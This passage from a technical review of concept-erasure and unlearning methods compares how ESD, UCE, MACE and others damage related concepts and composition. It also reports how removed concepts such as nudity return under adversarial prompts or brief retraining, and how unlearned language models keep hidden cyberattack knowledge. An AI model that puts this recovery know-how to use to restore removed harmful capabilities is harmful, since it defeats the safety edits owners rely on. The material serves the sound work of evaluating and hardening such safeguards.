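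The user sets a strength λ between 0 and 1, and the activation becomes (1 − λ)a + λT(a). The maps have to be fitted layer by layer, with the earlier ones switched on, because editing one layer changes the input to the next. When suppressing a concept, the method changes only activations within the range seen in the unwanted examples. Without this restriction, the owner can merge the map into a neighbouring linear layer, which adds no computation when the model runs. The restriction prevents a simple merger because the model has to check the range each time.

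The target was toxic language in the language models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, and an unwanted concept in text-to-image diffusion models. Rodríguez and colleagues report that the map matched or beat earlier steering methods on language models without any tuning, and that it also worked for removing concepts from images and controlling style. Reducing toxicity is rather different from removing a concept, because toxicity is a manner of writing. A model that writes less toxically may retain all its earlier knowledge, so the result doesn't show that activation transport could remove knowledge, as ELM is meant to do.

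### Sharing an objective, an intervention or a program

ESD's objective has now turned up in four kinds of model:

| Method | Prediction that training changes | Replacement | Weights trained | What the design made necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | noise | empty prompt | U-Net layers | – |
| Z-Erase | velocity | empty prompt | adapters for text tokens | keeping image tokens out of the update |
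| EAR | internal prediction for each image token | prompt without the target | first five layers | windows and a loss cutoff |
| ELM | next-token probabilities | novice introduction | adapters in early layers | texts on the subject; for small models, a fluency term |

The same objective is thus easy to use across architectures, but it does not guarantee successful removal. Feng and colleagues distinguish between the distribution an owner wants and the family of distributions that a method can reach with the available access and computing power. In Z-Image Turbo, fine-tuning the shared projections never produced a model that had lost the target concept but could still generate images. Giving the text separate weights made such a model reachable with the same objective.

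Intervening on activations depends less on the model's design, because any neural network has activations that an operator can read and overwrite. Activation transport does this for text and images, and TruS does something related for speech. The operator still has to collect examples and fit the maps again for every model. Unless the owner can merge the edit into the weights, someone who receives the model can run it without the edit.

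The programs themselves have carried over least from one architecture to another. Z-Erase ran with identical settings on two models, but both are single-stream diffusion transformers. EAR's windows need a sequence of image tokens, and the redaction of GANs needs a discriminator. Activation transport probably comes closest to a single program for different architectures, because its fitting procedure is the same for a language model and an image generator. Only the examples and the list of layers have to change.

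## Side effects, and whether the concept is gone

A procedure that runs on many architectures can still damage the models or leave the target concept easy to recover. Researchers have measured both problems mostly on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so their results are useful for identifying what can go wrong but are a poor guide to how often it happens in newer designs.

### Damage to related concepts

Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *EraseBench*, tested five removal methods mainly by asking the edited models for things that nobody had wanted to remove. They used over 100 concepts and more than 1,000 prompts, and grouped the concepts by their relation to the target:

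- similar objects, such as tigers and cheetahs after the removal of "cat"
- similar artists, such as Paul Cézanne after the removal of Van Gogh
- members of the same category, such as koi after the removal of "goldfish"
- pairs that often occur together, such as the sun and the moon, or a lock and a key.

They generated ten pictures per prompt and used CLIP to identify the subject. The table shows how often CLIP recognised the requested concept, which should be low for the targets and their synonyms and unchanged for everything else. Of the two methods not yet described in detail, Receler trains small "eraser" layers placed after the cross-attention layers, and AdvUnlearn combines ESD's objective with training against adversarial prompts.

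| Method | Target objects | Their synonyms | Similar objects | Similar artists | Same category | Paired concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 69.1% | 92.1% | 88.5% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 68.3% | 82.7% | 61.0% | 87.5% | 86.1% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 50.5% | 65.9% | 40.3% | 65.1% | 70.6% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 37.7% | 66.4% | 49.2% | 66.9% | 70.7% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 39.1% | 64.3% | 27.4% | 60.1% | 64.6% |
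| Receler | 8.1% | 20.0% | 65.4% | 22.8% | 36.7% | 57.5% |

UCE did the least damage, but it also left the target recognisable in 42% of pictures, so it may have preserved more partly because it removed less. However, damage doesn't rise evenly with removal. ESD and Receler both lowered the scores for similar objects by around 20 percentage points, although Receler removed far more of the target. Receler did more damage than ESD in the other columns, especially to members of the same category.

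The losses for paired concepts are harder to explain by appearance, since a lock doesn't look much like a key. Amara and colleagues suggest that the model links such concepts because they often appear in the same pictures. Whatever the cause, an owner who removes one concept in a pair should test the other.

Some individual losses are also much larger than the averages. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025), a later version of the same paper, reports that when Receler removed "cat", CLIP's recognition of tigers fell from 100% to 27%, and of lynxes from 94% to 12%. Houses and hot air balloons stayed at 100%, so a test on unrelated objects like these would have missed the damage. Bui and colleagues found that the choice of replacement affects how much other concepts are damaged, so some of these losses might be avoidable.

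Removing a concept can lower the quality of other pictures even when they remain recognisable. Amara and colleagues measured visible faults with an automatic score, on which higher is better. After the removal of "cat" with UCE, the score fell from 88 to 72, slightly below the scores for MACE and AdvUnlearn. They also showed 11 people pairs of pictures of related concepts, one from the original model and one from a model edited with UCE, in random order. Participants preferred the original model's picture for overall quality in 74% of answers, for freedom from distortion in 68%, and for fit to the text in 56%. Most of the other answers about fit were neutral. The participants all came from the researchers' own institution, and they judged only UCE, the gentlest of the five methods.

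After a concept is removed, the model can produce only part of what a complex prompt describes. After MACE removed "cat", a prompt for a tiger on a rocky outcrop produced the mountains and the blue sky, but no tiger. To measure such failures, the researchers used the language model Gemini 1.5 to write questions about each prompt and answer them from the picture. Over several related concepts, the average score fell from 77.6 to 74.3 with UCE, 68.6 with AdvUnlearn and 67.9 with MACE.

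### Damage to composition

Removing a concept can also spoil images for unrelated prompts, such as "a green banana and a brown dog". In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) removed nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 17 methods and variants. They then ran T2I-CompBench++ and GenEval, two standard tests of composition that check whether a picture has the right objects with the right colours, positions and numbers.

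They measured removal on 200 risky prompts from I2P. They also rewrote each prompt into its nearest harmless version ("a naked man" became "a man") and had a question-answering model score how well the new pictures matched the rewritten prompts. The table shows nine of the 17. Higher scores are better, except for FID. ResAlign-u is the variant of ResAlign that prioritizes preservation.

| Method | Nudity removed | T2I-CompBench++ | GenEval | Harmless rewrites | FID |
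|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.321 | 0.459 | 0.273 | 17.9 |
| SPM | 59% | 0.322 | 0.463 | 0.265 | 18.0 |
| UCE | 93.5% | 0.324 | 0.440 | 0.268 | 18.2 |
| ACE | 99.5% | 0.321 | 0.466 | 0.233 | 18.3 |
| ResAlign-u | 100% | 0.312 | – | 0.242 | 18.5 |
| ESD | 93% | 0.287 | 0.408 | 0.248 | 18.0 |
| MACE | 89.5% | 0.267 | 0.386 | 0.173 | 18.8 |
| AdvUnlearn | 100% | 0.203 | 0.412 | 0.097 | 18.5 |
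| SalUn | 100% | 0.166 | 0.137 | 0.070 | 23.0 |
| EraseDiff | 100% | 0.052 | 0.016 | 0.020 | 73.1 |

In Komaei Koma and colleagues' results, methods that remove more tend to do worse at composition, but the exceptions are too large to support their conclusion that the trade-off is consistent. Six of the 17 methods removed nudity from all 200 prompts, with losses on T2I-CompBench++ ranging from 3% to 84%. ACE removed almost as much and lost nothing on either test, while MACE removed less than UCE and lost more. Strong removal therefore doesn't have to ruin composition, at least for nudity. But ACE and ResAlign-u lost 15% and 11% on the harmless rewrites, so they still caused damage close to the target.

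FID misses most of this. AdvUnlearn reduced the T2I-CompBench++ score by more than a third but raised FID only from 17.9 to 18.5. FID doesn't take the prompts into account, so it doesn't penalize a good picture of the wrong thing. This seriously weakens the evidence for many removal methods, since FID on ordinary captions is often the main measure of preservation.

Editing usually harms a model's ability to draw two objects together more than its ability to draw one. With ESD, the GenEval score for single objects fell only from 0.925 to 0.903, while the score for two objects fell from 0.351 to 0.240. Komaei Koma and colleagues also report large losses in placing objects correctly, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 could barely do this before editing. All of the GenEval percentage changes for position are multiples of one thirteenth, which suggests that the original model got only 13 pictures right.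 UCE's drop of 38.5% would then mean five fewer correct pictures.

### Removing several concepts

The damage can also grow with the number of concepts removed. Zhou and colleagues removed Snoopy from FLUX, then Snoopy and Mickey Mouse, then those two and SpongeBob. The table shows FID for pictures of dogs after each stage and the CLIP score for SpongeBob after the last stage. SpongeBob's CLIP score was 29.0 before removal.

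| Method | Dogs, one removed | Dogs, two removed | Dogs, three removed | SpongeBob, CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 70.1 | 92.0 | 97.3 | 21.9 |
| EraseAnything | 28.8 | 47.6 | 61.6 | 21.6 |
| SAFREE | 36.1 | 54.8 | 59.5 | 21.8 |
| UCE | 24.6 | 24.9 | 24.9 | 26.6 |
| Uni-AdaVD | 9.3 | 11.0 | 11.7 | 20.5 |

EraseAnything's FID more than doubled. Its FID also rose for pictures of legislators, who have little in common with cartoon characters, from 36 to 44 to 91. UCE's figures for dogs hardly changed, but it left SpongeBob mostly intact. Uni-AdaVD removed all three characters with little added damage, probably because it changes only the value vectors that resemble a target, and few words in a prompt about dogs resemble SpongeBob.

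A test with three targets is too small to show where a method fails. UCE worked for 100 artists in Stable Diffusion but failed for 500, and speech models also get worse at separating permitted from forbidden voices as the list of speakers grows. An owner who expects 50 requests therefore needs to test with 50 targets.

### Avoiding the concept or making it unlikely

An edited model that no longer draws churches may only have stopped connecting them with the word "church", or it may have lost the ability to draw them. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) describes these as two mechanisms. In "guidance-based avoidance", the target's prompt now guides the model toward something else. In "destruction-based removal", the prompt still guides the model toward the target, but the model has become unlikely to produce such pictures, so it produces something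 similar instead.

Bayes' rule, which ESD also uses, makes the difference clearer:

$$P(x\mid c)\propto P(x)\,P(c\mid x).$$

P(x) is how likely the model is to generate picture x without a prompt, and P(c|x) is how well prompt c fits that picture. Avoidance changes P(c|x) for the target's prompt, and destruction lowers P(x) for pictures of the target.

Suppose that without a prompt, 2% of a model's pictures show churches, 2% show castles and 96% show other things. The word "church" fits these three groups with probabilities 0.9, 0.1 and 0.0005, and "chapel" has the same probabilities. Avoidance makes "church" fit all three groups equally, while destruction makes pictures of churches a thousand times less likely.

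| Prompt and model | Church | Castle | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| "church", original | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| "church", after avoidance | 2% | 2% | 96% |
| "church", after destruction | 0.7% | 80% | 19% |
| "chapel", after avoidance | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| "chapel", after destruction | 0.7% | 80% | 19% |

A test with the word "church" would pass both edited models. Only the other word tells them apart.

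Lu, Kriplani and colleagues compared seven methods on ten objects and three artistic styles. Two of them, gradient ascent and the task-vector method, act directly on the probability of the target. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to do better on the target, then moves the original's weights in the opposite direction. The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the removed concept, first with plain prompts and then as a range over five recovery tests. The last column gives the recognition rate for unrelated concepts.

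| Method | Removed concept, plain prompts | Removed concept, recovery tests | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6–6.5% | 52.2% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 2.4–11.0% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 1.1–21.2% | 52.8% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 16.6–36.9% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 7.2–58.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 21.0–65.9% | 71.3% |
| UCE | 4.4% | 21.9–71.2% | 75.0% |

In a sixth test, every method scored between 62% and 69%, and the unedited model scored 78%. The score also covers parts of the picture that the edited model didn't generate, so it is weak evidence of differences between the methods.

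All seven methods look successful with plain prompts, but the recovery tests show differences between them. Gradient ascent and the task vector behave as if they destroy the concept, while UCE and ESD-x behave as if they only make the model avoid it. STEREO and RECE resist some tests much better than others, so destruction and avoidance are better seen as the ends of a scale. RECE would look strong to someone who ran only the test with the 7% result.

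The three methods most resistant to recovery of the removed concept also did worst on unrelated concepts. General damage can't be the main reason for their resistance, however, because the model edited by gradient ascent still drew unrelated concepts recognisably in 52% of pictures.

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues also looked at what the models drew in place of the target. Gradient ascent and the task vector often produced the same substitute, like the castle in the example, while both versions of ESD produced more varied pictures. This evidence is weaker, as they concede, because avoidance can also lead to a consistent substitute, such as the replacement an owner chooses for UCE.

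### Bringing a concept back by further training

Someone who has the weights can also train the model again. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, removed ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then retrained the edited models briefly, in two different ways. A classifier recognised the objects in this share of pictures:

| Stage | ESD | UCE |
|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 74.9% | 74.9% |
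| After removal | 0.5% | 11.2% |
| After one kind of retraining | 76.7% | 48.8% |
| After the other kind | 47.0% | 58.3% |

Retraining also brought back artistic styles removed with ESD. Removal lowered their average CLIP similarity from 0.219 to 0.093, and retraining raised it to between 0.217 and 0.666. In a timing test on one object, retraining took less than seven minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

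Liu and Zhang conclude that ESD and UCE suppress concepts without eliminating them. This is plausible because the concepts return quickly with further training, but such training can also teach a model something new, and they had no comparison model that had never been trained on the objects. Some of their results do look like new learning. After UCE and one kind of retraining, the classifier recognised chain saws in 98.5% of pictures, compared with 77.3% for the original model. For golf balls, the same retraining lowered the figure from 68.5% to 15%. Whether the model recovers the concepts or relearns them hardly matters to an owner who wants to release the weights, since it can draw most of the objects again either way.

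Kong and Chaudhuri believe, but don't prove, that no removal method can stop someone from restoring a removed concept by training the model on a collection of the unwanted material. They add that removal still makes this harder, because someone without enough recordings of a voice couldn't restore it that way. By this argument, removal protects a private person better than a celebrity, whose recordings are easy to find.

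### Why the probability may never reach zero

Kong and Chaudhuri do prove a narrower result, for a family of generators called normalizing flows. A flow is a smooth, invertible function F that turns a list of d random numbers z, drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution, into an output of d numbers. Let X be any set of outputs with positive volume, such as all pictures that a detector would label as churches. The probability that the flow produces something in X is

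$$P(F(z)\in X)=P(z\in F^{-1}(X))=\int_{F^{-1}(X)}\mathcal N(z)\,dz,$$

where F⁻¹(X) is the set of inputs that lead to X, and 𝒩 is the Gaussian density. A smooth function can't turn a set of zero volume into one of positive volume. Since F turns F⁻¹(X) into X, the set F⁻¹(X) must have positive volume as well. The Gaussian density is positive everywhere, so the integral is positive. An owner can edit the weights in any way, and as long as the result is still a flow, every such X keeps some probability.

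The proof doesn't apply to every generator. A GAN usually turns a short list of random numbers into a much longer list of pixel values. Its possible outputs form a surface with zero volume in the space of all pictures, and this surface may miss X completely. The proof therefore doesn't cover the bird generator in Kong and Chaudhuri's own experiment.

Diffusion models are more like flows, because they start from noise of the same size as the output. With an exact sampler that adds no further noise and a sufficiently smooth network, the process is invertible and the proof applies. In Stable Diffusion, the proof applies to the compressed image, before the decoder turns it into pixels. Real samplers take a limited number of steps and may not be exactly invertible. A similar result holds for language models for a different reason. They give every possible next token, and therefore every text,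 a positive probability, unless the operator cuts off the unlikely tokens.

Even where the proof applies, it doesn't show how large the probability is. Suppose a flow produces a church only when one random number exceeds 10. The probability is about 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴. At a billion pictures a day, the first church would take about 360 billion years on average to appear. A flow trained without any pictures of churches would also give them a positive probability, so retraining from scratch fails this standard too. A usable definition of "gone" has to specify a rate and which attempts to raise it the model must withstand.

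### Resistance to recovery

For image models, the broadest set of such rates comes from Zhou and colleagues, who ran four collections of attempts to recover nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 after it had been removed. The table shows the average success rate, the rate for the most successful collection, and FID on ordinary captions.

| Method | Average success | Highest of the four | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
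| SalUn | 6.2% | 12.7% | 48.0 |
| STEREO | 7.8% | 13.4% | 25.7 |
| ReCARE | 8.0% | 9.3% | 25.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 10.4% | 20.4% | 24.1 |
| MACE | 15.7% | 34.6% | 23.7 |
| Uni-AdaVD | 27.2% | 41.1% | 17.2 |
| RECE | 34.4% | 64.2% | 21.3 |
| SAFREE | 40.9% | 46.3% | 21.1 |
| AdaVD | 42.6% | 56.9% | 11.1 |
| SPM | 48.0% | 67.6% | 20.0 |
| ESD | 57.8% | 76.1% | 17.7 |
| UCE | 57.9% | 79.2% | 17.6 |
| Concept Ablation | 60.4% | 82.8% | 17.2 |
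| Safe Latent Diffusion | 70.7% | 86.3% | 17.4 |

Every method with an average below 16% has an FID above 23, and those with an FID below 18 all average at least 27%. SalUn resists best on average but has by far the worst FID. (Komaei Koma and colleagues' 23.0 for SalUn isn't comparable, because the two teams calculated FID differently.) ReCARE comes close to SalUn's average with about half its FID, and has the lowest maximum of all, so strong resistance doesn't require as much damage as SalUn causes.

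A success rate can also be high because the method never removed the concept, rather than because it resists recovery weakly. In Zhou and colleagues' ordinary test, which made no recovery attempts, Safe Latent Diffusion still left 298 of 406 nudity detections, which may account for much of its 71%. None of these rates were measured on FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3. The same methods removed very different amounts of nudity from those models, so an owner can't assume that the rates carry over.

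Language models have the same problem. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) describes how a model can appear to have forgotten information without that information being hard to recover. 何 (2026) reports in *AI 遺忘機制破功 微軟研究揭對抗提示洩漏率逾七成* that 72.8% to 84.3% of the Microsoft study's recovery attempts succeeded after unlearning by fine-tuning, compared with 87.5% without unlearning.

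### What to measure

A person who uses a removal method should run every check on the original model as well, since a score for the edited model means little by itself. For image models, the following checks would catch most of the failures above:

| What to check | Measure |
|---|---|
| Similar, same-category and paired concepts | recognition rate for each concept, including the lowest |
| Harmless versions of the target's prompts | question-answering score for the match between picture and prompt |
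| Unrelated prompts with several objects | GenEval or T2I-CompBench++ |
| Visible faults | people's choice between unlabelled pairs of pictures |
| The full list of targets | the same checks after the last removal |
| Recovery without changing the weights | success rate for each kind of test, including the highest |
| Recovery by further training, if others will get the weights | how often the target appears after a fixed amount of training |

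FID can still detect a general collapse like EraseDiff's, but it shouldn't be the only measure of preservation. The last check ideally needs a comparison model that never learned the target. If training one would cost too much, the owner can still report how much training it took to bring the target back.

For voices, the owner should report speaker similarity instead of the recognition rate, along with word error rate, and give both separately for the permitted speakers who sound most like the removed person.

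A language model may still have knowledge that its answers don't reveal. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026) describes Anthropic's test of 23 models that had gone through unlearning for knowledge about cyberattacks. Some did little better than guessing when they had to choose among four lettered answers. But when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to the text of each answer, 14 of the 23 still ranked the right one first on most of the questions they could answer before unlearning. The owner should therefore measure these probabilities as well as check the model's answers.

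The number of outputs limits what any of these tests can establish. If the target appears with probability p, the chance of seeing it in none of n independent pictures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A model with a perfect score on 200 pictures could therefore still fail 1.5% of the time. To rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence, the owner needs about 30,000 pictures with no failures, and even then the result holds only for prompts like the ones in the test.
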